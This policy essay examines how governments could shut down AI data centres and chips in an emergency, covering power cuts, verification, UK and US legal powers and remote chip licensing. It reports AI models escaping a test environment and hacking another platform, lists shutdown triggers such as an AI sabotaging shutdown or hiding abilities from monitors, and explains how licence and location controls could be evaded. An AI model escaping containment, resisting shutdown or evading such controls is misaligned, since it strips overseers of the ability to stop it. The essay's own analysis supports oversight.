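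Some planned data centres won't use the grid at all, so cutting off grid power would have no effect on them. Pomerantz (2026) writes in *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* that Amazon is developing a 7.6-gigawatt data centre in West Texas that would burn gas to make its own electricity. Microsoft is developing another, of about 2 gigawatts, with the oil company Chevron 30 miles away.

Officials would have to shut off the gas or the turbines, and they might have to stop several turbines. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) simulates a site that needs eight gas turbines at maximum load and has two more. In principle, the site would still have enough power if officials stopped two of the ten. Closing the pipeline would be simpler, provided the site had no other fuel.

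#### What a sudden cut does to the grid

Cutting off a large data centre is also a risk for everyone else on the grid. Power stations have to match demand from second to second, so voltage and frequency rise when a lot of demand disappears. In July 2026 a mechanical failure took a power line in Northern Virginia out of service at 7:56 a.m., and data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts promptly disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage so much that another 1,099 megawatts disconnected. Controllers at PJM, the regional grid operator, reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well within the 30 minutes their standards allow.

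A campus such as New Carlisle uses about a quarter of the amount of power that left the grid that morning, so PJM could probably cope with losing it. Losing several such campuses at once would be more dangerous, especially on a smaller grid. Officials should call the grid operator before the utility so that the operator can reduce generation in step with the shutdown.

In July 2026 the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to switch to their backup generators during a heatwave so that residents could run their air conditioning (Hale 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). An emergency order in October let a power distributor direct its largest customers to do the same if necessary (Combs 2026, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*). Officials and grid companies therefore have some practice in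 contacting these sites quickly. But such orders are meant to keep the data centres working, so a shutdown order would have to cover the generators as well.

### Checking that the machines are idle

A government that orders a shutdown needs a way to verify it. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest disconnecting the data centre from its main and backup power. Inspectors could then check how much power it is drawing and how much it can generate on site, or perhaps use thermal imaging.

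Utility meters alone can't confirm that data centres have shut down. On 22 July 2026, they would have shown grid demand falling by thousands of megawatts at data centres that were still running on their generators. Heat is harder to hide, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which has to leave the building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that large AI sites generally have distinctive thermal signatures.

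Power readings clearly show when a big training run has stopped. The example site's power draw would drop from 130 megawatts to almost nothing. Training also makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together, which caused power swings of tens of megawatts when Meta trained Llama 3.1. Such swings would also stop.

It is much harder to tell whether one copy of a model is still running. At the example site, 36 chips would use about 47 kilowatts, or less than 0.04% of the normal load. If the building kept 5 megawatts for lighting, cooling and ordinary servers, those chips would use less than 1% of the remaining power. An inspector with only a power meter would probably miss them.

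An inspector also cannot easily work out what the remaining electricity is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes estimating how fast the chips are computing by multiplying the power they draw by the number of operations they perform per unit of energy. The second figure varies with temperature, wear and other conditions, and some of the power goes to moving data or leaks away. An inspector can be certain that a chip is idle if it draws no power, but not if it draws only a little.

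To switch off some machines and leave others running, someone has to look inside the data center. Scher and Thiergart propose unplugging particular chips or servers and confirming it with cameras or inspections. AI chips need racks, cooling and network cables to work, so the operator could prove they are off in many ways, such as stacking them all on a table. This would convince even a hostile foreign inspector, but it would take a very long time with 100,000 chips. In an emergency at one company, having an official stand beside the unplugged racks would usually be enough.

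### Keeping them idle

Because training can resume from a checkpoint, restoring power or reopening an account could restart the job that officials wanted to stop. The operator should therefore delete the job from the queue, cancel the customer's credentials and separate the stored weights from the chips before turning anything back on. It should not wipe everything immediately, because investigators will probably want a copy of the data.

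If the operator cooperates, a locked account and occasional visits may be enough. If the lab owns the building, officials would need more. Scher and Thiergart describe permanent cameras and joint monitoring of everything that goes in or out, so that nobody can secretly add, remove or alter chips. These measures were designed for treaties between rival states, but they would work equally well for one government and one company. They cost little compared with the data centre, and they catch a restart that a weekly visit would miss.

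Pressure to end a shutdown will grow the longer it lasts, particularly if it has also stopped machines unrelated to the emergency.

### What else stops

The collateral damage is greatest when officials cut the power to a shared building. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend keeping AI chips out of buildings used for other important computing.

The London outage in October gives some idea of which services can fail when a shared building loses power. Customers of the digital bank Revolut had trouble withdrawing cash, making transfers and topping up their cards, according to Digital Journal's *Power outage hits Google Cloud services, disrupting UK banks* (2026). A source close to the matter blamed these problems on the Google Cloud failures. Google said later the same day that it had mitigated the problem for most customers. A deliberate shutdown would probably last longer, because the operator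 couldn't restore the power until officials agreed.

An outage at Microsoft in November shows how many public bodies can depend on one provider, though it wasn't a power cut. It affected police departments, schools and governments, as well as OpenAI (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). One of the worst effects was at a hotel in Germany that relied on email to warn it about chlorine. No official listing essential services would have thought to include a hotel's email, but the warning never arrived and 15 guests suffered chlorine poisoning (Paganini, 2026, *The Microsoft Outage Left 15 Hotel Guests Poisoned by Chlorine*).

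The financial cost can be large too. New Relic, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, estimates that a serious outage costs a business $1.85 million an hour on average. At that rate, a two-day outage would cost a single company about $89 million. New Relic has an interest in a high estimate, and many customers would lose far less, but a large cloud data center can serve many customers.

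Cutting power to the biggest AI campuses is less likely to disrupt unrelated services. At Abilene, where OpenAI is the only known user, a power cut wouldn't stop an unrelated bank's payment system, though it could affect a bank that used OpenAI's models. The risk is greater at the smaller, shared sites where a stolen or adapted model is more likely to be running. There, a power cut might stop an attack on a hospital but also shut down the hospital's own records system, if both were running in the same building. Switching off only the attacker's racks would avoid that, but the operator would have to know which racks they are.

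## Who may order a shutdown, and how quickly

A prepared operator can stop a lab's chips within minutes, but officials need legal authority to make it do so. Neither Britain nor the United States has a law written for this purpose. Existing emergency powers probably allow British ministers to close a data centre within a day. American officials have several narrower powers, none of which clearly covers an American lab whose own system has gone wrong. Legislators in both countries have proposed new powers, which would apply to data centres in Britain and to companies that offer models in the United States.

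### A British order to the building

Sobel's amendment, numbered NC12, would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" over data centres and the AI systems in them. Under the text on the UK Parliament website, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

1. Something has compromised the security or operation of a relevant network or information system.
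2. An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" caused this or contributed to it.
3. The compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Something must therefore have gone wrong already, but ministers wouldn't have to wait for the catastrophe itself.

Data centres that train or run AI would need to have equipment for carrying out a shutdown order, maintain a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Neglecting these duties would be a criminal offence. If ministers reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or was about to, the regulations could let officials close the premises and turn off the machines. The amendment doesn't expressly make it an offence to refuse the shutdown order, although the regulations could add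 that.

Within seven days of giving an order, the minister would have to lay before Parliament a report explaining the reasons for it, and try to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to approve the order. The data centre could reopen only after its operator had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another.

The amendment's right to go to the High Court applies only when officials have closed premises or turned off machines themselves. The court could then confirm, change or cancel what they had required, and could award compensation. An operator that obeyed the minister's order would not get this right. It could still seek judicial review, the usual way to challenge a minister's decision, but English courts don't normally award damages just because a decision was unlawful. An operator that resists could therefore have a better claim to compensation than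 one that cooperates.

The amendment defines "used or deployed" as made available to a substantial number of people in the UK, or to providers of essential services. On a literal reading, ministers couldn't order the shutdown of a stolen model that a gang runs secretly on rented British chips, or of a model still in training, because neither has been made available to anyone. The amendment also says only that regulations "may" create the shutdown power, so even if Parliament passed it, a government that disliked the idea could decline to write the regulations.

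### An American order to the company

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would apply to an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices. If an hour on an H100 chip costs $2.50, $100 million buys 40 million hours, enough to run about 18,500 H100s for 90 days. The bill would cover a company that operates such a system, offers it to others and, with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

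These companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. The company would carry out these measures itself, and no official would have a physical switch, as the German broadcaster DW notes.

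The Homeland Security secretary, after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a shutdown after any of four kinds of incident:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- it hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
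- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario"

The last of these is extremely broad because it has no minimum level of harm. An AI agent that deletes a customer's files while pursuing a goal of its own might qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order has to be proportionate to the incident.

The company would have to obey "as soon as practicable", keep the model weights and records, tell users, and confirm to DHS that it had finished. DHS would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. A request to the secretary wouldn't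 suspend the order, and the bill has no provision suspending it during a court challenge.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. But a lab with sales of $20 billion a year takes in about $55 million a day, so it might lose less by paying the fine than by stopping. DHS could impose the fine only after notice and the chance of a hearing, which would take time. The attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, but the bill doesn't let officials turn off the machines themselves, which Sobel's amendment could allow.

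#### The incident behind the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own. In *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, Rozen (2026) quotes Lieu calling the bill urgent, common-sense legislation for a model that has "gone rogue". But the sponsor's copy is dated 13 July, so the disclosure can't have been the original reason for writing the bill.

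The bill might not have applied to this incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that OpenAI had not released the model involved. Lawyers could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an environment that lets a model into another company's computers is not well controlled. It would be harder to argue that the bill covers an unreleased model, because it applies to companies that offer a system to others.

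### What each order would miss

A British order to a data centre wouldn't stop a model that runs abroad, even if British hospitals use it every day. An American order can go to the developer instead, so DHS could tell OpenAI to stop a model everywhere, including at Stargate UAE. Foreign governments have noticed that they depend on these American decisions. Politico reports that, the day before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, news emerged that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

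The American order would fail when the company doesn't control the copy of the model. In Colgan and colleagues' example, a firm adapts a licensed model for cyber operations. H.R. 9917 wouldn't cover that firm, because it doesn't rent the model to others and probably earns far less than $500 million from it. The bill might cover the developer, but the developer can't reach the machines running the model. Goryachev, who writes about companies' use of AI, describes the reverse problem, in which a business can disconnect an agent from its own systems but the provider still controls the underlying model.

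The gap is smaller for copies hosted by the big cloud providers. Under H.R. 9917, a provider that earned enough from selling access to a lab's model would be covered even if it hadn't developed the model, so DHS could send it a separate order.

Newly released models are a bigger gap. If a lab releases a model in March 2027, it will have earned nothing from that model in 2026. Unless "such technology" means the whole family of models, the lab wouldn't be covered for the new one until January 2028. DHS could fix this when it updates the definitions, which it would have to do every year. It would also need to watch the $100 million threshold, because even at the slowest rate of improvement in training methods that Barnett cites, a model that costs $100 million to develop today would cost about $33 million next year.

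Neither proposal would do much to stop training. The American bill lists ways to stop people using a model, and the British emergency test can be met only by a model that people already use. A government would need another law to halt a dangerous training run before the model was released.

Britain could try to regulate foreign developers directly. Smith reports that the government's October clause on inspecting and testing AI companies would apply to companies anywhere in the world. A shutdown law could have the same scope, but Britain would struggle to enforce it against a company with no staff or machines in the country.

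### Where the proposals stood at the start of December 2026

H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and neither chamber had voted on it. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before newly elected members took their seats in January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may then improve, because Democrats will control the House and Lieu, whom they elected caucus chair on 18 November, will hold their fourth-highest post there.

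The bill competes with the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. As introduced, that act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lieu told Bloomberg Government that federal standards shouldn't limit what states can require. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep the more protective state laws, but no bill text had followed. A dispute over state law that has little to do with shutdowns could therefore stall a kill-switch clause.

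In Britain, members of the House of Lords took up the idea of a switch as the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill moved through Parliament. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that they called it a "vital safety net". The government rejected a switch a week later, mainly because a British one wouldn't stop models abroad. A major vote on the bill was due on 24 November, according to *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office still said the government would pass the bill, and its summary of the bill didn't mention a shutdown power.

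On 18 November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten critical gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. One is the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment (discussed under "Power to stop"). Another is weak control over training and over models that companies use internally before release.

The committee seems to have a wider power in mind than Sobel does. It says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company disagree about a model's safety, and such a disagreement could arise long before anything goes wrong. But it concedes that most leading models come from firms outside the UK's jurisdiction, so a British power to halt deployment would mainly keep a model away from British users. Committee member Chris Bloore also sponsors Sobel's amendment.

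### What American law already allows

Congress wrote the main emergency statutes for wars, foreign threats and shortages. Each would allow part of a shutdown:

- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Officials could use it to make American cloud providers drop a foreign lab, possibly the same day. It fits an American lab badly because it covers property in which a foreigner has an interest. A determined government lawyer might point to the lab's foreign shareholders or customers.
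- The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication", which should include the cables into a data centre. The president must first proclaim a war or a threat of war. An AI attack by a hostile state might justify that, but an accident at an American company probably wouldn't.
- The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of electricity in an emergency. Its list of emergencies includes shortages and "other causes". It is about keeping power flowing, however, so a court might not accept it as authority to cut off a customer whose computers are dangerous.
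- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The government could perhaps order a cloud provider to give a lab's chips to someone else. Most of the act's powers last only as long as Congress keeps renewing them.

The last option has a partial precedent. In 1942 the War Production Board used wartime allocation powers to close most American gold mines, hoping that the miners and equipment would move to more useful work. The mines were a lawful industry, and the order lasted until 1945. But the government said it wanted the resources for the war, and a president who only wanted AI chips to sit idle would have a weaker case.

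### Could officials lawfully cut the power?

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut an escaped AI system's electricity fast enough. Officials would have to find the machines and overcome backup power, and the law is unclear about who may order the cut and on what grounds. If the companies involved won't act voluntarily, forcing a shutdown would realistically require going to court, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

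US electricity regulation supports the legal part of their argument. States generally regulate the supply of electricity to customers, while federal regulators deal mostly with wholesale markets and long-distance transmission. State rules usually require a utility to serve customers who pay and to warn them before disconnecting them. The rules make exceptions for hazards such as dangerous wiring, but their drafters didn't have dangerous software in mind. If federal officials asked a utility manager to cut a lab's power, the manager could reasonably ask which law allows it and who will pay if it turns out to be illegal.

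Three arguments point the other way.

A 2015 addition to the Federal Power Act created a much faster power for "grid security emergencies". If a malicious electronic attack is about to disrupt equipment that the grid needs, the president can declare such an emergency in writing. The energy secretary can then give orders to the grid's owners, operators and users without notice or a hearing. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the AI system has broken into utilities, so this power might apply. But the order would have to protect the grid, so it wouldn't cover an AI system that only attacked hospitals. A company could also argue that a malfunctioning program isn't "malicious".

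Courts can act quickly. A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone to seize property used in a crime, or can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side. In 2011 the Justice Department used seizure warrants and a restraining order against Coreflood, a network of infected computers. It took over the servers that controlled the network and sent the infected machines a command to stop. This is a better precedent for an AI shutdown than anything in electricity law, because officials acted directly against the machines they wanted to stop. The approach works best against a human criminal, because if an AI system acted by itself, prosecutors might find it hard to say who had committed the crime.

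Third, a government can act before a court decides whether the action is legal. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court took about eight weeks to rule that he had no power to do so. The Pentagon's ban on doing business with Anthropic lasted almost a month before a judge blocked it. If a president ordered a data centre closed, an operator that didn't want a fight would probably obey for at least a few days.

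The first two arguments narrow Colgan and colleagues' conclusion but don't overturn it. Officials still can't count on a fast, lawful power cut in most emergencies, though a warrant might work within hours if the site is known and there is a human suspect. The third argument concerns what a president could get away with, whereas Colgan and colleagues asked what the law allows.

### Existing powers in Britain and the European Union

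Britain's emergency law is much broader. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency is an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security in the UK. Human welfare includes health services, communications, and the supply of money, food and energy. In an urgent emergency, ministers can have the monarch make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including confiscating or destroying property. If that would take too long, a senior minister can make the regulations alone.

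An AI system that was shutting down hospitals would meet this definition, so ministers could probably make regulations ordering a British data centre to close without waiting for Sobel's amendment. They would have to show that the measure was urgent, necessary and proportionate, and that ordinary law might not be enough. The regulations would lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers laid them before Parliament if the two Houses hadn't approved them by then. Anyone who broke them would face at most three months in prison, or a fine.

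British governments have been very reluctant to use this power, and didn't do so even during the Covid-19 pandemic. A minister might hesitate to use it for the first time on a technical problem that few of those involved understood. The act also does nothing to prepare data centres. Ministers already have most of the legal power, so the best argument for Sobel's amendment is the equipment, secure channels and exercises it would add.

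As Goryachev notes, Article 93 of the EU AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. It allows the European Commission to ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw the model from the market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

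This would be slow in an emergency. The Commission will usually want documents and an evaluation of the model first, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The article gives the Commission no control over chips, so it can't send anyone to turn off a data centre. The article's advantage is that it covers American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe. A lab that earned €20 billion a year could be fined €600 million, which is a good reason to withdraw a model within weeks but wouldn't stop the model immediately.

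### A judge before or after the order

A draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October 2026, would require the government to show a court that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking the model. This requirement would protect a lab from an official with a grudge, a risk Anthropic knows from its dispute with the Pentagon. But it would also delay every justified order, and the evidence might be poor in the first hours of an attack. The government would also struggle to stop a model likely to become dangerous in six months, because the risk must be imminent.

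An expert quoted in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power* points out that the power to order a shutdown can be abused if too few people hold it and becomes useless in an emergency if too many share it.

A simple calculation shows when a government should have to get a judge's approval before ordering a shutdown. Suppose it wants to give four shutdown orders, two justified and two not. A judge would take six hours on each, approve both justified orders and refuse one of the unjustified ones. Asking first would delay the two justified shutdowns by six hours each, adding 12 hours of danger. It would also prevent one needless shutdown, which would otherwise last seven days (168 hours), the time H.R. 9917 gives a company to complain and DHS to answer.

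168 ÷ 12 = 14

In this example, the government should act before getting approval only if an hour of the emergency does more than 14 times as much damage as an hour of needless shutdown. An AI system that is disabling hospitals would probably meet that threshold, but a suspicious training run wouldn't. If a judge reviewed every order within 48 hours, the threshold would fall to 4 times, so quick review afterwards is a good substitute for approval beforehand.

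Under American surveillance law, the attorney general can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent at once in an emergency, but must apply to a special court within seven days. A shutdown law could copy this with a shorter deadline. H.R. 9917 provides a much weaker check, because the secretary who gave the order also conducts the first review, and the company has to start any court case itself.

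#### When orders end

An order with no end date leaves the company to persuade somebody to lift it, whereas one that lapses automatically requires the government to show that it is still necessary. Existing emergency powers usually have a time limit, but neither of the new proposals does.

| Power | Who decides | Judge first? | When the order ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's amendment (UK) | Secretary of State | No | No fixed date, and the operator must finish a review before reopening |
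| H.R. 9917 (US) | Homeland Security secretary | No | No fixed date |
| Civil Contingencies Act (UK) | Ministers, usually through the monarch | No | Within 30 days, unless ministers make new regulations |
| Grid security emergency (US) | President, then the energy secretary | No | Within 15 days, unless renewed |
| Temporary restraining order (US) | Federal judge | Yes | Within 14 days, unless extended |

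Two weeks seems a sensible limit for a shutdown order. It is long enough to stop an attack and start an investigation. An order could lapse while a dangerous system is still intact, but officials with good evidence should be able to get an extension.

#### Who pays

Compensation would make operators more willing to obey, and it would give ministers a reason to lift an order once the danger had passed. The American bill doesn't provide any, and the constitutional protection of property may not entitle operators to it. The owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 sued for their losses, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1958 that the government owed them nothing.

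The cost of idle machines would be affordable in a real emergency. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, a one-gigawatt campus costs about $21 million a day if its owner spreads the cost over five years. Two idle weeks would cost about $290 million, less than three times the damage that H.R. 9917 treats as grounds for a shutdown. Lost sales could cost the lab much more. A government could reasonably pay for the idle hardware, and for lost sales only if the order turned out to be unjustified. A lab whose own carelessness caused the emergency should get neither.

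## Disabling chips from a distance

No government has shown that it can remotely switch off AI chips in another country. The nearest thing in use is software that lets some owners of newer Nvidia chips prove where those chips are. Researchers have designed chips that would stop unless someone kept renewing their permission to run, but these designs still lack working prototypes.

A chip that could be disabled remotely would matter most in places like Stargate UAE, where the US can withhold new chips but has no known technical way to stop the ones already there.

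### Timing a chip's answer

Location verification works by measuring how quickly a chip replies. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, or about 2,000 km in 10 milliseconds. A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most about 1,000 km away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

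The delay gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Cables take detours, routers hold up traffic and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip in the next street could also take 10 milliseconds to reply. The delay doesn't reveal the direction either. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km around a server in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta and southern Thailand. Checks from several servers narrow the area to where their circles overlap.

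The 1,000 km figure also assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a radio link could keep the chip up to 1,500 km away and still answer in time. A strict check has to use the speed of light in a vacuum because no signal can travel faster. The 1,500 km limit is still useful for export controls. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds can't be there.

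A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location than a fast one. If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip is at most 6,000 km away, but it may be much closer and on a congested network. Officials should treat a late reply as a reason to test again or send an inspector.

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, that distance corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to identify the country in most cases, but not to distinguish neighbouring data centres. The method also can't show who is using the chip, so a banned lab that rents a chip in Malaysia would pass the check.

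Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough to verify chips' locations, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. Protecting each chip's private key is harder, as Scher and Thiergart explain. An owner can't make a chip seem closer by delaying its replies, but if someone extracts the key, a device in a permitted country can answer in the chip's place.

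### Licences that run out

An operating licence could let a government disable a chip remotely, which knowing the chip's location doesn't do by itself. The licence is a signed message that lets the chip run until a set time or for a set amount of work. The chip checks the signature, and it stops or slows down if no new licence arrives before the old one expires. A government that controls the licences can therefore shut down a chip by not renewing its licence. Disconnecting the chip from the internet doesn't help the owner, because the licence still expires.

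The licence period sets the longest time a chip can keep running after the government withdraws permission. A chip that renewed a 24-hour licence just before the decision can run for nearly 24 more hours. A shorter period shuts chips off sooner, but a chip also stops if a broken connection prevents renewal, so a long enough failure of the licensing service would disable law-abiding customers' chips too.

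Suppose each chip asks for a new licence when half of the old one remains, and the renewals are spread evenly over time.

| Licence period | Longest run after withdrawal | Average run after withdrawal | Licensing failure that every chip survives | Renewals per day for 1 million chips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 48 million |
| 1 day | 24 hours | 18 hours | 12 hours | 2 million |
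| 30 days | 30 days | 22.5 days | 15 days | 67,000 |

If licences lasted an hour, an hour-long outage of the licensing service would stop every chip that depended on it, including any that hospitals were using. With 30-day licences, a lab that lost permission could still finish the last month of a training run. One day looks like a reasonable compromise for most customers. Officials could also give short licences to the few clusters large enough to train a leading model, and long ones to everyone else.

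Even one-day licences would be too slow to stop a cyberattack. No chip would stop in the first 12 hours, and after that about 8% would stop each hour. A training run that needed nearly all its chips would soon be disrupted. But one copy of a model needs only a few dozen chips, so it could move to those with the newest licences and keep running for almost the full day. A prepared data centre operator can stop the same chips within minutes, so licences are most useful where nobody on site will obey an order to shut down.

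A licence could instead limit the amount of computation. In one design Ansari describes, each authorised computation uses up part of an allowance. A lab could stretch its allowance by running the chips more slowly, so a day's worth at full speed would last ten days at a tenth of the speed. A time limit avoids this, but it needs a clock that the owner can't turn back.

#### What happens at the deadline

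Designers have to choose what an unlicensed chip does. Under a RAND proposal called Offline Licensing, it would run at 1% of its normal performance. Ansari compares this to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features for customers who pay. At 1%, a 90-day training run would take about 25 years. A lab with a million slowed chips would still have, in theory, the computing power of 10,000 normal ones, but any model spread across them would answer about a hundred times more slowly.

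James Petrie has proposed a harsher version, in which thousands of small security blocks would be spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs. If a block's allowance ran out, it would introduce faults that made the chip useless. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Fitting the blocks on the chip is therefore a minor problem. It's harder to protect so many exposed blocks from an owner with time, money and physical access to the chip.

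The timing of the licence check also matters. Reuters reported in May 2025 that US Representative Bill Foster was planning rules to keep unlicensed chips from booting up. A check only at start-up would keep smuggled chips from entering service, but it wouldn't interrupt a chip that was already running. An owner who expected a shutdown could avoid restarting the machines. An emergency stop therefore requires chips to keep checking their licences while they run.

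### Kill commands and networking limits

A government could also send a chip an order to stop. This could work in seconds, and a failure of the government's servers wouldn't shut anyone down. But the chip has to receive the order, and training clusters can run without an outside connection, so a lab that expected an order could disconnect its cluster and carry on. A licence works better than an order against a lab that has had months to prepare.

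The two designs also fail in different ways. A stolen signing key would let an attacker turn off every chip that obeyed kill commands, whereas under a licence system it would let a lab keep its own chips running indefinitely. An attacker could cause an outage under a licence system without the key, by blocking the licensing service for long enough.

Ansari's "remote disablement" covers several ways of using such controls after a chip is sold. One is region locking, in which a chip stops working if it can't verify its location. This would disable smuggled chips, but it would not stop a lab from using its chips in an approved country.

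Networking limits are meant to hinder large training runs without stopping chips from running models for users. Chips in a small group, or pod, can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside, so pods are hard to combine for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast internal links and an external connection suited to sending text.

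One proposal, which began with a request for comment from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would limit communication outside a pod of 128 chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Suppose several pods are training a model with a trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and each pod has to send out 2 bytes per parameter, or 2,000 gigabytes, after every step. If the whole pod shares a 1-gigabyte-per-second connection, this takes about 33 minutes, far too long for a step that would otherwise take seconds. If each chip has its own such connection, it takes about 16 seconds. The limit could therefore cripple training or only slow it, depending on whether regulators apply it to the whole pod or to each chip.

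The limits also become less effective as training methods improve. Newer methods exchange data less often, and Ansari reports that startups have already used them to train models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are small by frontier standards, but a limit fixed in hardware is hard to tighten later. No published analysis has found a speed limit that would block frontier training and still allow other heavy scientific computing.

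Networking limits would not help in an emergency, since they would not stop any running model. Their advantage is that they need no command or licence renewal, so a government can't use them to shut down a foreign customer's service on a whim.

### What exists and what is still on paper

Ansari rates each mechanism by its most advanced publicly documented form. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear way to be built yet.

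| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use on installed chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks in software | Near-term | On some recent chips, if the owner runs the software |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Requires R&D | No |
| Operating licences | Near-term using existing security features, requires R&D against hostile states | Perhaps, if the owner accepts new software |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D | No |
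| Remote disablement | Requires R&D, and speculative politically | No ready method |
| Networking limits in the chip | Speculative | No |
| Networking limits in the building | Near-term | Yes, with physical access |

Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed to need years of research. They think physical inspections could locate chips immediately, but remote checks would probably need better protection against tampering.

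Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about networking limits, which they think engineers could probably introduce with minor changes to existing technology. Ansari's "speculative" rating applies to limits built into the chip, whereas Scher and Thiergart have in mind a data centre that inspectors can enter and monitor. Their version is closer to being ready, but it does little to extend a government's reach because someone has to be in the building.

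The other promising option is a secure processor that controls an AI chip from inside a protective enclosure. Scher and Thiergart believe engineers could design and test one form of it in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Someone would still have to install it. A foreign government might agree to that under a treaty, but a lab trying to escape a shutdown would not.

#### Location checks already on the market

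Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). The software monitors the health of a customer's GPUs, and it can also use data from the servers and communication delays to judge whether the GPUs are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent company, Alphabet, does something similar with its own TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

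On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said the software covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, and that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use it. Even if each of the 100,000 chips were as powerful as five H100s, they would make up less than 3% of the world's AI computing power, based on Stanford HAI's estimate of 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

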